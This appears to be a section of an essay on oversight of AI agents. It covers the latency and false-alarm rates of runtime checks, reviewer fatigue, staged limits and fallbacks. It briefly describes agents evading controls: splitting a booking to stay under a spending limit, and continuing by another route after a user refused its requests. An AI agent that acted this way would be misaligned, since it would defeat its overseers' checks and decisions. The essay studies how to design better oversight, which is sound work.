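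In a test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Five percent of the calls were delayed by more than 14.7 milliseconds and one percent by more than 23.1. At the median delay, 200 calls would add less than two seconds in total, while an LLM typically needs 1 to 30 seconds for each response. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

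These results show that such checks are fast enough for most office work, but 48 attacks are too few to establish that Aegis rarely misses one. If its true miss rate were 6%, the chance of stopping 48 in a row would be

(1 − 0.06)^48 ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. So even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. That calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the 48 in the test, whereas real attackers can change their methods once they know how a check works. The researchers acknowledge that they built Aegis themselves and that independent tests would strengthen their case.

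False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Aegis flagged only 6 of the 500 harmless calls (1.2%), but at that rate, a company whose agents make a million harmless calls a day would get about 12,000 false alarms daily. The sample is small, so the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 4,000 to 26,000. If the agents also made ten harmful calls a day and Aegis caught every one, only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real.

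### A time budget for three decisions

A check is useful only if it finishes in time. If *r* is the time needed to record an action, *c* the time to check it and *i* the time to intervene, then

*r* + *c* + *i* < *T*

where *T* is the time available. If the check holds the action back, *T* is how long the action can wait before the delay itself does damage. If the action has already begun, *T* is the time left before the harm becomes irreversible.

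Suppose a trading program has 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) to act before a favorable price disappears. Aegis would take about 830 times that long, but simpler checks can fit. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds checks on agents' tool calls into the core of an operating system, reports 0.02 microseconds for a limit on the number of calls and 0.73 for adding a record to a hash chain.

If a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a person steps out 20 metres ahead, it needs about 14 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². It must therefore start braking within the first 6 metres, or 0.45 seconds. If the driving model takes 0.1 seconds to choose an action and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, about 0.15 seconds remain for recording and checking. In the freight example, by contrast, the carrier's price might be valid for 30 minutes.

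| Check | Time needed | Trade: 10 microseconds | Braking: 150 milliseconds | Freight: 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call limit and hash-chained record | 0.75 microseconds | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Aegis | 8.3 milliseconds (median) | Too slow | Fits | Fits |
| Review by an LLM | 1 to 30 seconds | Too slow | Too slow | Fits |
| Approval by a person | About 80 seconds in the freight example | Too slow | Too slow | Fits |

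Aegis is not a tool for checking a car's brakes, but its timing shows that some software checks would fit within the 150 milliseconds available. A small second model in the car might also be fast enough, and running it alongside the first model could save time. A human supervisor could not check the action in time, because even a one-second delay, like the one in Uber's Tempe car, would be almost seven times too long.

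Trading differs from logistics and self-driving because a check that finishes too late costs the firm a profit but may harm nobody. A regulator could therefore require slower checks than traders would choose. Without a legal duty, each firm has a reason to skip any check that its competitors skip.

The time budget also has to cover the slowest checks. One call in a hundred took Aegis more than 23.1 milliseconds, and a car that makes ten decisions a second would face such a delay about every ten seconds. Fast recording can also lose data. The system in *Governed MCP* keeps about 30,000 records in a buffer before moving the oldest to storage, so a crash could destroy the newest records, which an investigator would probably need most.

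People and slower models can still influence fast decisions if they do their work beforehand. A risk manager can't approve each trade made in microseconds, but can take a week to decide how large the firm's position may become.

### How many approvals can a person handle?

A freight company has time to ask a person before an action takes effect, but it may not have enough staff to review every alarm. Reviewing 12,000 false alarms a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 hours, which is full-time work for more than a dozen people.

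Reviewers also become less careful when nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but in a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had inserted. The rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's model reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands.

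*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, quotes Anthropic's own benchmarks for a model that reviews its agent's actions. The model wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of real cases where the agent had gone too far. The article also quotes Anthropic's warning that the model can't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic benefits if customers let its agent work without interruption, so independent tests would be welcome.

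People did better in the experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who approved actions one at a time let through 40% of the overreaching actions they were shown. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who instead wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, although only 16 people had written rules. A fixed rule is faster than a human reviewer and isn't affected by fatigue, but it works only on problems that its writer anticipated.

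*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person more often can make a system less safe. Its example compares a program that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. If the first program refers 60% of harmful actions and its fresh reviewer catches 80% of those, together they stop 48% of harmful actions. If the second refers every harmful action but its exhausted reviewer catches only 10%, they stop 10%. These percentages are invented, but the 10% catch rate is close to what Anthropic measured.

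A company should therefore limit the number of requests as well as the number of bad actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for reviewers. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. An agent can wait for an answer, but under this limit the company can't expand its use of agents without paying for more review or reducing the need for it.

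Better requests can reduce that need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions letting people review a whole plan before it begins, or change a proposed action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone. For the pumps, the request could state the price, the limit and the deadline for free cancellation, so the manager would know which bookings need the most care.

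### Harm built from permitted steps

Every order in the Knight case could have passed a limit on the size of a single order, because SMARS was designed to send small orders, and the harm came from how many it sent. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the combined size of the small orders against the original order, so that a program stuck in a loop can't keep trading. Citigroup's $2 billion limit had a similar weakness, because it applied to each stock separately and the order contained 349 stocks.

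A running total is quick to check, but someone has to decide what to add up. A total for each shipment would catch a freight agent that split the pumps' booking in two to stay under 5,000 euros. If the agent could also divide the pumps into two shipments, the company would need a total for the customer or the day, which would catch more evasion but also stop more ordinary work.

Some patterns can't be detected by keeping a running total. Coscia's spoofing was visible only across many orders, and the trades in the invented NVIDIA case looked suspicious only to someone who knew about the altered headline. A reviewer needs the agent's history to recognise such a pattern, and probably more time than is available before a single action takes effect.

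A harmful pattern of actions usually takes longer than any one of them, so a model that is too slow to approve each action in time could still stop the pattern partway. If an agent needs five actions a minute apart to cause a loss, a model that takes 30 seconds to review its history could stop the agent after the second or third. In the NVIDIA case, a reviewer would have had two days between the altered headline and the first purchase.

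That reviewer also needs to know what the agent tried and failed to do. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the software doesn't keep a record of each refusal, a later request may look harmless. A company can prevent this by applying the refusal to the purpose of the action, such as deleting a customer's files, as well as to the specific command.

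### When stopping is dangerous

An email can usually be held until someone has checked it, but a car keeps moving while its next action is held. If a check wrongly stopped 1.2% of a car's actions and the car made ten decisions a second, there would be a false stop about every eight seconds. The 1.2% rate comes from tests of ordinary tool calls, so it doesn't predict how a vehicle check would perform, but a vehicle check would need a much lower rate.

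Even a planned safety response can be wrong, as when the Cruise taxi pulled over after its collision. Staying still would have been safer in that case, but on a motorway it could leave a car in the path of a lorry. The car has to choose the right response from its sensor data, but a sensor fault may be the reason it needs to stop.

Suppose a trading program buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell $10 million of futures to protect the firm against a fall in the market. If a check stops the program between the two trades, the firm bears the whole risk of a fall. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down a trading system without creating disorderly trading conditions. This is harder than cancelling every open order, because the firm must also manage the positions it already has.

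*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a "fail-closed" check on AI agents, in which the software approves an action only if it can record the decision. This rule suits freight bookings, since an unrecorded booking could leave an auditor unable to establish who approved it. It would be dangerous for emergency braking, because a car whose recorder fails should still brake and then end the journey safely.

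### Limits in stages and checks afterwards

Companies can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. For example, a trading firm with a $2 million position limit could send an alert at $1 million and slow the program down at $1.5 million. At $2 million it could block any order that would increase the position but still allow orders that reduce it. A false alarm at the first stage would take a few minutes of someone's time instead of causing a shutdown.

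Slowing an agent down also gives people more time to intervene. Citigroup's software was programmed to spread the sales over the day, so only $1.4 billion of shares had been sold when the trader cancelled. If it had sent everything to the exchanges at once, cancelling 14 minutes later would have prevented far fewer sales. An agent that buys inventory could similarly place a small first order and wait for the supplier to confirm it before ordering the rest.

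When an agent does have to stop, it needs a fallback that suits its situation:

| System | Dangerous way to stop | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Leaving a purchase unprotected | Allow only trades that reduce the firm's risk |
| Car on a motorway | Braking to a halt in a fast lane | Slow down and leave the traffic lane |
| Car that may have hit someone | Pulling over | Stay still and call for help |
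| Agent shipping frozen shrimp | Leaving the pallet on a warm dock | Keep it in cold storage until a person decides |

Engineers can test these fallbacks before deployment, when no time limit applies. The tests should include cases where the software has classified the situation incorrectly, as Cruise's did.

For reversible actions, it may be enough for a company to let most proceed and review a random sample afterwards. Random samples are good at finding common faults. If a reviewer checks 300 approved actions and finds no harm, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. But 1% of a million actions is 10,000. If only ten in a million are harmful, a sample of 300 has about a 0.3% chance of including one. The company should therefore examine expensive, unusual and irreversible actions much more often than routine ones.

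*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends secretly adding known failures to the requests that people review, to measure how many they catch. If reviewers miss eight of twenty planted failures, they are probably missing real ones too. The company can then send them fewer requests and see whether they catch more.
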